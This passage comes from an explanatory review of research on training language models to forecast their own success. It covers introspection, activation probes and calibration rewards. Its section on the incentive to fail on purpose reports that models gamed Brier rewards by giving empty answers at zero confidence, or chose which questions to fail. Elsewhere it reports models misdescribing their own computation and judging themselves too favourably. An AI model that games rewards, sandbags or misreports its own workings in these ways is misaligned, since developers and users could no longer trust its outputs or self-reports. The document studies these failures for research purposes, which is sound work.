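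Leng and colleagues then retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence only for the better answers. This lowered Llama's calibration error on the common-sense questions from 17% to 12%, so the reward model's bias toward confidence has some effect. But Llama's AUROC didn't improve, moving from 0.58 to 0.56. We would expect this if preference training mainly affects tone.

Models also judge themselves too favourably in other ways. In *Strangers to Themselves*, they predicted 15 percentage points less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a typical AI agent. Training that rewards agreeable answers could cause this, but the difference doesn't show which stage of training is responsible.

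### Not seeing how an answer came about

A model may also be unable to describe the computation that produced its answer. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model by today's standards, to add 36 and 59 and traced how its internal features influenced one another as it answered.

Researchers found that Claude used two parallel paths to add the numbers. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and that favours answers ending in 5. Claude combined the two results and answered 95.

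The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers saw no sign that Claude had used it. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that guidance. If so, training could improve either skill without affecting the other.

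Other models don't seem to use the school method either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve that circles as it climbs. They propose that the models add two numbers by a kind of rotation, like moving the hands of a clock.

A model's structure limits its access to its own earlier computation. When it writes an explanation, it can access that computation only through attention, which copies information from earlier positions in the text. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that the model's early layers can access only the early stages of that computation. Later layers can access later stages, but the model then has fewer layers left in which to use the information.

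The essay also describes a test by Laine and colleagues (2024), who asked models how many tokens were in short strings of text. Models were bad at this, even though that number determines how many positions they process. The essay's author once considered this damning but now thinks the task is harder than it looks. Attention takes weighted averages, which are poorly suited to counting, and models have little reason to attend separately to the parts of a word.

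The addition example is limited evidence. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, even for short prompts, so Claude may have done something the researchers couldn't see. People also have no idea how they recall that 6 plus 9 is 15, but they can usually report carrying the 1, because they do it as a separate step and pay attention to it. So the example shows a difference between people and models only if we compare Claude's rapid mental arithmetic with a person's step-by-step working.

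Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee an accurate report either. When the researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of.

Researchers could test the explanation further by disabling the path that estimates the sum, so that Claude had to add another way. If Claude's description of its method changed to match, the description would depend on the computation after all.

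A model can predict whether it will succeed at a task without knowing how it does the task. Claude can be wrong about how it adds and still be right that it can add two-digit numbers. To make that prediction, it needs only some internal sign that its answer will be correct.

### Is the information missing or only unreported?

Claude has an internal sign of what it knows. Anthropic found features that make Claude decline to answer by default, and "known answer" features that activate for familiar names and suppress the refusal. Claude answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude said that Batkin plays chess.

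This mechanism can fail without any interference. If Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, the features may still suppress the refusal, and Claude then makes up an answer. So Claude has and acts on some information about its own knowledge, but that information partly reflects whether a name is familiar.

To find out how much information of this kind a model has, researchers can train a probe to predict whether its answer will be right and compare the probe with the model's stated confidence. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did this with six models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of a question, before it had written anything. They then let the model answer, and averaged the activations separately for the questions it got right and the questions it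 got wrong. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

w = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

The further a new question's activations lie in this direction, the more likely the model is to answer correctly, according to the probe. The researchers found each model's direction using general trivia questions, then applied it unchanged to other kinds of question.

They compared the probe's forecasts with the confidence the model stated when asked, and with the forecasts of a classifier trained on the same record of right and wrong answers as the probe. The classifier saw only the text of the question, converted to numbers by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the AUROC of each forecast for two of the models.

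| Questions | 8B stated | 8B text only | 8B probe | 70B stated | 70B text only | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Countries of cities | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
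| GSM8K | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

*8B is Llama 3.1 8B and 70B is Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.*

On factual questions, the smaller model's stated confidence was no better than guessing, although its activations contained useful information about whether it would be right. The larger model's stated confidence was more informative, but it still left out much of what the probe found in the model's activations.

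The text-only classifier did well on the trivia it was trained on, and beat the probe there for the smaller model. But it did worse than the probe on the new factual questions, probably because it had learned which kinds of trivia question the model tends to get wrong. So the activations must contain information that this representation of the text lacked. But that information may not be private to the model, since Ashuach and colleagues found that another model's activations often predict success just as well.

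The probe also had an advantage over the model's own statements because it was trained on thousands of marked answers, while the model was never taught to state its confidence. As few as 160 questions were enough to train a reasonably good probe, though. The probe isn't an upper limit on what a model can report, because the larger model's stated confidence beat it on simple arithmetic.

No forecast worked well on GSM8K. Lugoloobi and colleagues had more success by training their probes directly on mathematics. For three small Qwen models giving one answer per problem, the probes' AUROC averaged between 0.68 and 0.84 across three mathematics datasets. So a direction learned from trivia may fail on GSM8K because mathematics needs a different direction, not because the activations contain no information about whether the model will answer correctly.

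Less information about whether a model will succeed may be available in advance when it has a lot of reasoning to do. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, it solved more of the mathematics problems (92.0%, up from 86.6%), but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe reached 0.76, which suggests that some of the information was still there in a form that was harder to read. But the more complex probe did much worse than the simple one at predicting how often the model would solve each competition problem. Some of what decides the outcome may arise only during the reasoning, and so be absent from the activations beforehand.

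Programming results also depend heavily on the questions. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small coding model, the probe's AUROC was 0.91, but a classifier given only the words of each problem reached 0.86. The problems were self-contained and much shorter than the software repairs that coding agents attempt.

A probe that predicts correctness may also be detecting the model's own judgement of its answer. Correctness and that judgement usually agree, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) found that when a model was confident in a wrong answer and rejected a right one, ordinary probes often gave the wrong answer the higher score. Lu also separated the two signals in four models of up to 14 billion parameters. The signal for the model's own judgement carried over between mathematics and factual questions in all four, but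 the signal for actual correctness did not, and its scores fell below chance.

Lu's probes judged answers that models had already given, so the result may not apply fully to probes that see only the question. But Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues similarly noticed that when models replied "I don't know", the activations tended to lie at the low end of the direction, which suggests that the direction tracks confidence as well as correctness. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers came from Mistral 7B, which gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

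### What this means for training

If a model's activations already contain the information but the model doesn't report it, training only has to teach it to do so. The probe results suggest that this could be fairly easy for factual questions, since a few hundred graded answers were enough to find the right direction in the activations. If training rewarded accurate forecasts, it would also stop rewarding confidence regardless of accuracy.

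If a model has no information about whether it will succeed at a particular task, no reward can make it report that information. Training could still lower its average confidence to match how often it fails overall. The model would then be better calibrated but no better at choosing which tasks to attempt. This is a serious possibility for long tasks, where success may depend on events that haven't happened when the model makes its forecast.

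Lu's results suggest another limit. A model trained to report its own judgement faithfully would still be wrong whenever that judgement was wrong. To correct confident mistakes, it would have to use outcomes to learn which of its judgements to distrust.

Training on outcomes would also give the model a kind of record of its attempts, stored in its parameters, but the record may go out of date while the model is learning it. *Strangers to Themselves* fine-tuned models on their own past behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour they had trained on, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour.

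## How would reinforcement learning teach a model to predict its own success?

A reward for accurate forecasts has to be chosen carefully, because some plausible rewards teach a model to exaggerate and others give it an incentive to fail.

### Where the idea came from

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained models to predict "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each question and counted how many were right. They then added a small extra output, called a value head, and trained it to predict from the question alone how often the model would answer correctly. They also tried having the model state the probability in words, but set that version aside. The training was supervised and used no reward. They acknowledged that the predictor might be learning how hard a question is in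 general instead of what this model knows.

Perez and Long made a broader proposal in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023). They wanted evidence on whether AI systems have morally significant states such as pain. A model's claims about such states are poor evidence because the model may only be imitating people. They therefore proposed training models on questions about themselves that researchers can check. They hoped the models would learn to consult their internal states and keep doing so on questions that nobody can check. The paper expanded a 2022 blog post by Perez, and Long presented the same ideas to philosophers in the 2023 article mentioned at the start.

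Many of the checkable questions concern capability, such as whether a model could perform a certain task or how its abilities would change if it had internet access. Binder and colleagues later explored the hypothesis that this kind of training would make self-reports more reliable.

Perez and Long also wanted to restrict how a model reaches its answers. They would remove descriptions of its abilities from the training text and limit its computation so that it couldn't judge its competence by writing many trial answers. These restrictions are unnecessary if the goal is only good forecasts.

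*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that Xu and colleagues were using the Brier score as a reward in reinforcement learning by 2024.

### The training procedure

For forecasts made before an attempt, the training would go as follows:

1. The model attempts a task several times. The task might be a mathematics problem or a software repair.
2. A checker grades each attempt as a success or a failure.
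3. In a separate conversation, the model sees the task and states its chance of success without attempting it. The developers sample a group of these forecasts, each of which may follow some written reasoning.
4. Each forecast earns a reward that depends on how close it came to the outcome.
5. The update makes forecasts with above-average rewards more likely, along with the reasoning that led to them, and makes the others less likely.
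6. The process repeats with other tasks.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version in which the model reads a problem and decides whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system, instead of giving a probability. The researchers first let the model try each problem five times, and labelled the problem "solve" or "delegate" according to the results. The reward is +1 if the model's choice matches the label and −1 otherwise.

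The label depends on how many of the five attempts must be right. Yang and colleagues required at least one right answer for open-ended mathematics and at least three for multiple-choice science questions, where guessing is easier. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success on each attempt. The problem would get the label "solve" 83% of the time under the first rule and 16% under the second. A model trained on these labels learns to predict whether it would get enough answers right in five attempts, and the chance of that can differ a lot from its chance of success on a single attempt.

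In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), developed by Damani and colleagues, the model answers first, then analyses what might be wrong with the answer and states its confidence. RLCR therefore trains the model to judge answers it has already given rather than to predict its success beforehand, though the mathematics of the reward is the same in both cases.

### Why the Brier score rewards honest forecasts

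Let *c* be the stated chance of success and *p* the true one. Let *Y* be the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Since lower Brier scores are better, the reward subtracts the score from 1:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

The attempt succeeds with probability *p*, so the expected reward is

1 − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = 1 − p + 2pc − c²

Adding and subtracting *p*² gives a more useful form:

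expected reward = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The term p(1 − p) reflects randomness in the outcome, and no forecast can change it. The last term penalizes any gap between the forecast *c* and the true probability *p*, and it is zero only when *c* equals *p*. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* uses this reward and gives an equivalent formula.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing a repair, and the developers sample four forecasts. The table shows each forecast's reward after a failure, its reward after a success, and its expected reward. The last column shows its expected advantage, which is its expected reward minus the group's average (0.66).

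| Forecast | After failure | After success | Expected reward | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.43 | −0.23 |
| 70% | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.63 | −0.03 |
| 30% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 | +0.13 |
| 20% | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.78 | +0.12 |

The honest forecast of 30% earns the highest reward on average, but never on a single attempt. If the repair fails, a forecast of 20% earns more, and if it succeeds, 90% earns more. The model therefore needs many graded attempts to learn the honest forecast. On average, 30% also earns only slightly more than 20%, so training will correct large errors much faster than small ones.

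The same reward encourages discrimination, which means telling likely successes from likely failures. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success on half its tasks and a 90% chance on the other half. If it can't tell the two kinds apart, its best forecast is 50% every time, for an expected reward of 0.75. If it learns to tell them apart and forecasts 10% or 90% to match, the expected reward rises to 0.91.

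### Rewards that teach exaggeration

A simpler reward would subtract the plain distance between forecast and outcome:

reward = 1 − |c − Y|

If the model states a probability *c* of success, this reward is *c* after a success and 1 − *c* after a failure. When the true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward is 1 − *p* − *c*(1 − 2*p*). If *p* is 0.3, an honest forecast of 30% would get an average reward of 0.58, but a forecast of 0% would get the highest, 0.70. For any task with a chance of success above 50%, the best forecast would be 100%. A model trained this way might still learn which tasks it is more likely than not to succeed at, but its forecasts wouldn't be probabilities.

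Developers can mostly avoid the problem by comparing the forecast with the success rate over many attempts, because the distance between the two is then smallest when the forecast is close to the true chance of success. If they compare it with a single outcome, they need a proper scoring rule.

Even a small addition to the reward can change which forecast maximizes expected reward. In some of its experiments, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* adds a bonus of 0.4c(1 − c) to the Brier reward, where c is the forecast, to keep forecasts away from 0 and 1. For a task with a 30% chance of success, that bonus raises the best forecast from 30% to about 36%.

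The training method can also distort a proper reward. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards vary. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this division pushes forecasts towards 0 and 1. The following invented group, again for a task with a 30% chance of success, illustrates this with the Brier reward.

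| Forecast | Expected advantage, average subtracted | Expected advantage, also divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.025 | +0.38 |
| 20% | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 30% | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 40% | +0.005 | −0.66 |

After a failure, these forecasts all earn similar rewards, from 0.84 to 0.99. After a success, the rewards vary more, from 0.19 to 0.64, and the lowest forecast earns the least. This large penalty normally deters a model from stating 10%. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the penalty relative to the small gain from a low forecast after a failure, so training favors the most extreme forecast.

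Bereket and Leskovec tested this with a toy model that had to learn 20 different probabilities, using a reward based on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Under standard GRPO, the model learned to state the lowest probability available whenever the true one was below 50%, and the highest whenever it was above. Without the division, its forecasts were well calibrated. They got similar results when they trained the language model Qwen3-4B to predict the outcomes of genetics experiments. Damani and colleagues also leave out the division.

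Yang and colleagues keep it, but this issue affects their method less. Each of their problems has one fixed label, so the same choice never earns a high reward one time and a low reward another.

### The incentive to fail on purpose

Rewarding accurate forecasts can also make a model's attempts worse. If a model forecasts its true chance of success, p, its expected Brier reward is 1 − p(1 − p), which is highest when the outcome is certain. A model that solves a task 90% of the time and says so gets 0.91 on average. If it instead writes nonsense and forecasts 0%, it gets a perfect 1. So if the reward shapes the attempt as well as the forecast, training favours answers that are sure to fail over answers that might succeed.

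Models do learn this strategy. Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained to answer questions correctly and trained it further with only the Brier reward, applied to everything it wrote. Its accuracy fell to zero because it gave empty or trivial answers with a stated confidence of 0. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same collapse on four sets of questions and calls the behaviour "confidence reward hacking".

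Damani and colleagues prevent this by adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer:

reward = Y − (c − Y)²

The expected value is then

p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)²

A model that reports its true chance of success, *p*, now earns *p*² on average. Failing on purpose earns 0, and the reward rises with the chance of success. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

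On hard tasks, though, this reward only weakly encourages better answers. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.10 in either case.

The relative weight of the two rewards also matters. If the Brier penalty counts double, an honest forecaster's expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p, the chance of success, is below 50%. The table compares an honest forecaster's expected reward under the three schemes.

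| True chance of success | Accurate forecasts only | Plus correctness | Plus correctness, Brier penalty doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Under the doubled penalty, a model should try when it is likely to succeed and fail on purpose when it isn't. Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with this penalty and compared it with a copy trained only for correctness. On one set of questions that required reading several sources, the model trained with the doubled penalty answered 53% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones correctly, compared with 63% and 21% for the copy. Its accuracy was proportionally much lower on the hard questions, which suggests that it was choosing where to fail. With the ordinary Brier penalty, accuracy stayed close to the copy's.

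However, a bad incentive doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. Under the same doubled penalty, accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but hardly changed on another. Damani and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they replaced the Brier score with the logarithmic score. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so no fixed reward for correctness can always outweigh it. In an artificial guessing game, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, but on real questions it kept trying to answer correctly. What a model learns depends on which strategies it happens to try during training, as well as on which would earn the most reward.

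Tan and colleagues give a simple test for any proper scoring rule, which compares the rewards for a right and a wrong answer when the model states a confidence close to 0. If the wrong answer gets more, the model may gain by failing on purpose. The doubled Brier penalty fails this test because, at zero confidence, a right answer gets −1 and a wrong one gets 0. The ordinary penalty passes because both get 0.

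Developers can also avoid applying the forecast reward to the attempt. Damani and colleagues tried applying it only to the part of the output where the model analyses and rates its answer. The model stayed accurate, but its calibration was worse than with the combined reward. Yang and colleagues reward output that contains no attempt, using labels from attempts made before training. Later failures can't change those labels, so the model has nothing to gain by failing.

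### A moving target

Fixed labels can become outdated during training. The model that makes the forecasts also does the tasks, so any training that changes its parameters can change its abilities. They may improve, especially if the reward includes correctness. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on questions that required combining several facts, its accuracy rose from 40% to 62%, so labels recorded at the start would have greatly understated its final accuracy.

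Suppose a model's chance of completing a repair rises from 30% to 60% during training. If the developers still grade its forecasts against the results of old attempts, the model earns the highest expected reward by forecasting 30%. Graded against new attempts, that forecast would have an expected Brier reward of 0.67, while a forecast of 60% would earn 0.76. Training on the old results would therefore teach the model to underestimate itself, and a test that used the same results would show perfect calibration.

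Fresh labels, taken from the model's current attempts, avoid this. In RLCR, each stated confidence refers to an answer the model has just given. Damani and colleagues suggest that the model's confidence may even become more robust because it must constantly adjust to the model's improvement, but they don't test this. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* uses fresh labels for one of its two kinds of training. The agent makes six attempts at each household task, as GRPO requires anyway, and the outcome of each attempt labels every forecast made during it. The other kind of training scores new forecasts against recordings of the untrained agent, whose outcomes never change.

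Forecasts made before an attempt take more computation to label this way, because the model has to make the attempts just so the forecast can be graded. Five attempts at a short mathematics problem take little computation, but repeating five attempts at a long software repair every time the model changes could take far more than the forecasts themselves. Developers could compromise by remeasuring the model's success rates at intervals chosen according to how quickly its abilities are changing.

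Yang and colleagues use fixed labels during training, but afterward they let each model attempt the test problems again, and they compare its choices with its current abilities. They also check how much of its original problem-solving ability it has kept. Both checks are necessary because a model could match its old labels perfectly after losing the ability they described.

### Why not just imitate the labels?

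If developers already have labels, they could use supervised fine-tuning to train the model to reproduce them. In principle, this can produce honest forecasts too, because it normally rewards the model according to the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, which is a proper scoring rule. Kadavath and colleagues trained their predictor this way.

Training a model to predict its own success can also make it worse at solving problems. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned six models to read a problem and reply with only "solve" or "delegate". On average, the models kept just 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Perhaps learning to reply with only a label made them stop working through problems. One model, Qwen3-4B, matched the old science labels more and more closely as its ability declined.

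With reinforcement learning, the models kept about 100% of their performance on average. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning raises the probability of some outputs the model already produces, whereas imitation can push it towards text it would rarely write. Yang and colleagues' version also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. But this can't be the whole explanation, because imitation still did worse at self-assessment when they added a similar penalty or mixed ordinary problems into training.

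Another possible reason is that in reinforcement learning, the model has to reason before it knows the label, which is closer to what it must do on a new problem. The reward then strengthens reasoning that leads to the right choice. Yang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on labels with explanations, but the model that wrote the explanations, either the same model or a stronger one, had already seen the label and only had to justify it. The fine-tuned models might therefore learn to write convincing explanations without learning how to reach the choice.

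Reinforcement learning works by comparing a model's different outputs for the same task, so if the model chooses "solve" every time, every choice earns the same reward and none is reinforced over the others. An overconfident model could therefore learn nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. Yang and colleagues get around this by starting with problems on which the model sometimes chooses "solve" and sometimes "delegate", then adding the rest once it has learned from those.

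## Has the training made models better at predicting their success?

Training has made small models clearly better at predicting which short problems they can solve. Agents working on longer tasks have improved less, and mostly at recognising tasks they will fail.

### Choosing to solve or delegate

Yang and colleagues trained six open models to choose between solving a problem and delegating it. Four were Qwen3 models (1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters) and two were OLMo2 models (7 billion and 13 billion). The mathematics problems ranged from school arithmetic to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary school students. The science questions had about ten answer options each. After training, they tested each model on 490 new mathematics problems or 700 new science questions.

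The researchers then checked each choice against five new attempts by the trained model, using the same rules as for the training labels (at least one right answer in mathematics, at least three in science).

Simply counting right choices would flatter an overconfident model. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 problems and chooses "solve" every time. It makes the right choice 80% of the time without identifying a single problem it will fail. Yang and colleagues therefore used macro F1, which starts by scoring each of the two choices separately:

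F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "delegate", precision is the share of delegated problems that the model couldn't solve, and recall is the share of unsolvable problems that it delegated. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "delegate" and "solve". The overconfident model gets 0.89 for "solve" and 0 for "delegate", so its macro F1 is only 0.44 out of a possible 1.

Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 0.51 in mathematics, above the 0.43 it would have scored by always choosing to solve. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 0.80, and the model could still solve as many problems as before. Supervised fine-tuning on bare labels instead lowered the score to 0.41 and left the model with 13.3% of its original performance.

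The table shows the macro F1 of all six models. The supervised column gives each model's best result from fine-tuning on labels, with or without explanations.

| Model | Maths: untrained | Maths: best supervised | Maths: reinforcement learning | Science: untrained | Science: best supervised | Science: reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
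| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

In mathematics, reinforcement learning worked best for every model, but only by a small margin for the two largest Qwen models. In science, fine-tuning matched it for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and beat it for Qwen3-14B. For these larger models, the main benefit of reinforcement learning in science was that it preserved their ability to solve the questions, whereas fine-tuning reduced that ability by between 6% and 12%.

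Fine-tuning can also teach a model how often to delegate without teaching it which problems to delegate. After learning from a stronger model's explanations, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its choices were right, compared with the 81.8% that would have been right if it had always chosen to solve. After reinforcement learning, 87.8% of its choices were right.

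A warm-up on problems where the models made both choices helped Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Without it, Qwen3-4B scored 0.70 in mathematics. Qwen3-8B scored only 0.49 and still chose to solve 484 of the 490 problems. The OLMo2 models already made both choices on most training problems and improved without a warm-up.

### How much of the gain comes from recognising hard problems?

The mathematics test combined 300 school problems, 100 harder competition-style problems and 90 AIME problems. A model could score well just by noticing which kind of problem it had. To measure this, Yang and colleagues randomly shuffled each model's choices among problems from the same source. This kept the number of delegated AIME problems the same, for example, but made it random which ones were delegated.

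Qwen3-4B's shuffled choices scored 0.70 on average, compared with 0.80 for its real choices and 0.51 before training. So about two-thirds of its improvement could have come from learning how often to delegate each kind of problem. The rest required it to distinguish between problems from the same source. All six models scored 0.03 to 0.10 higher with their real choices than with shuffled ones, more than chance could explain.

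The trained Qwen3-4B also responded to difficulty on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems it hadn't trained on. It chose to solve 90.7% of the easiest problems and 5.8% of the hardest, and its overall macro F1 was 0.67.

A model can recognise that a problem is difficult without knowing anything about itself. To test whether the Qwen models' choices followed their own abilities, Yang and colleagues compared them with OLMoE, a language model from a different developer. OLMoE and two of the Qwen models each made 32 attempts at each of 722 programming problems. After controlling for OLMoE's success rate on each problem, Yang and colleagues still found partial correlations of 0.22 to 0.32 between the Qwen models' choices and their own success rates. When they instead controlled for the Qwen models' own success rates, the choices had partial correlations of only 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's.

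The choices therefore reflect more than difficulty for OLMoE. They may still reflect difficulty for models like Qwen, because OLMoE was trained on different data. A model nearly identical to Qwen would have been a stricter comparison.

Yang and colleagues also swapped choices between Qwen models of different sizes and compared the share of problems marked "solve" with the share each model could solve. On average, the two shares were closer when a model used its own choices, but that average depends on the smallest model, whose choices matched its ability almost perfectly. The larger models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, were still somewhat overconfident after training, choosing to solve about 89% of problems when they could solve about 82%. The smallest model chose "solve" for 78.5% of problems, which was closer to the larger models' abilities than their own choices were.

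### Could a simpler method do as well?

One alternative is to leave the model unchanged and train a probe on its activations. Yang and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning on the two smallest Qwen models, running each method three times. In mathematics, the probe scored 0.70 and 0.71, while reinforcement learning scored 0.84 and 0.85. The science scores were 0.55 and 0.56 for the probe and 0.66 and 0.67 for reinforcement learning.

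In the same comparison, fine-tuning still didn't beat reinforcement learning when the researchers adjusted the fine-tuning to protect the models' abilities. Fine-tuning with the same warm-up came closest, scoring 0.65 for Qwen3-4B in science against 0.67 for reinforcement learning, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

Checking how often a model's repeated answers agree can also predict success, and it needs no extra training. For Qwen3-4B in mathematics, agreement among five answers predicted success almost as well as the trained model's choices did, with a score of 0.78 against 0.80. In science, agreement predicted success much better, at 0.75 against 0.64. For OLMo2-7B, too, the trained model's choices were more predictive in mathematics, while agreement was more predictive in science.

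Checking agreement, however, requires five full solutions, while the trained Qwen3-4B wrote only about 150 tokens before choosing whether to solve a mathematics problem. Attempting the problem can provide more information, but advance forecasts are useful because they take little computation.

### Transfer and routing

The training partly carried over between subjects. The two smallest Qwen models scored 0.79 and 0.78 in mathematics after training only on science, almost as well as after training on mathematics. Transfer from mathematics to science was weaker. Qwen3-4B scored 0.51 in science after training on mathematics, slightly below two of the fine-tuned versions and well below the 0.64 it reached after training on science.

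The training also carried over to programming. Before training, the same two models delegated at most two of the 722 programming problems, though they solved fewer than 17% of the hardest ones. After training on mathematics or science, they chose to solve at least 95% of the easy problems themselves but only 11% to 33% of the hard ones. Macro F1 rose from 0.36 to as much as 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 0.41 to as much as 0.63 for Qwen3-4B. The problems were self-contained and the researchers could check them with tests, so the results don't show that the training would carry over to repairs in a large codebase.

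Yang and colleagues then used the choices to pass problems from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. On the mathematics test, Qwen3-4B alone answered 69% of the problems correctly and Qwen3-235B answered 86%. When Qwen3-4B delegated 73 of the 490 problems, the pair answered 80% correctly. Delegating the same number at random would have given 72%, so most of the improvement came from choosing the right problems to delegate.

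Whether a small model should delegate a question also depends on the larger model's chance of answering it correctly. If the small model has a 20% chance and the larger one has 25%, delegating adds little, even though the small model will probably fail. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues rewarded each choice by the selected model's chance of answering correctly, minus a cost for using the larger model. For Qwen3-1.7B on the science questions, this reward gave the best balance of cost and accuracy among the practical methods they tested.

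A model's choices about when to delegate can also help select its training data. The researchers picked medical questions that a model was likely to delegate, leaving out those that seemed extremely hard or faulty. Training on the selected questions, 5% to 20% of the full set, raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 42% to 56% or 57%, while training on the full set raised it to 48%. Qwen3-1.7B did only slightly better with the selected questions than with the full set.

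*Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models* uses forecasts more directly to improve problem-solving. While the model answers a question, it separately predicts its success rate, the concepts it will use and the length of its solution. The researchers report that rewarding accurate predictions alongside correct answers can make the model better at solving problems.

### Judging an answer already given

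Other researchers train models to state their confidence in an answer they have just given. This comes too late to avoid a wasted attempt, but low confidence can still give users a reason not to rely on the answer.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR, their combined reward for correctness and accurate confidence. They trained it mainly on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from many questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They compared RLCR with training for correctness alone, with and without a separate model trained to judge the answers. They also tested every version on six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

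| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: AUROC | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate judge | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. The separate judge did almost as well on these questions, but it required a second model of the same size. On the other datasets, RLCR ranked answers much better than the judge, but its calibration error was still 0.21.

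Much of the improvement on HotpotQA could have come from learning the overall success rate. The Brier score was 0.37 after training for correctness only and 0.21 after RLCR. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would score about 0.24. The AUROC of 0.69 is better evidence that the model had learned to tell right answers from wrong ones.

On mathematics problems, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Damani and colleagues also tested a version that they first fine-tuned on 500 examples of how to analyse its uncertainty. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects fell sharply. They suspect that the fine-tuning erased some of what the model had learned.

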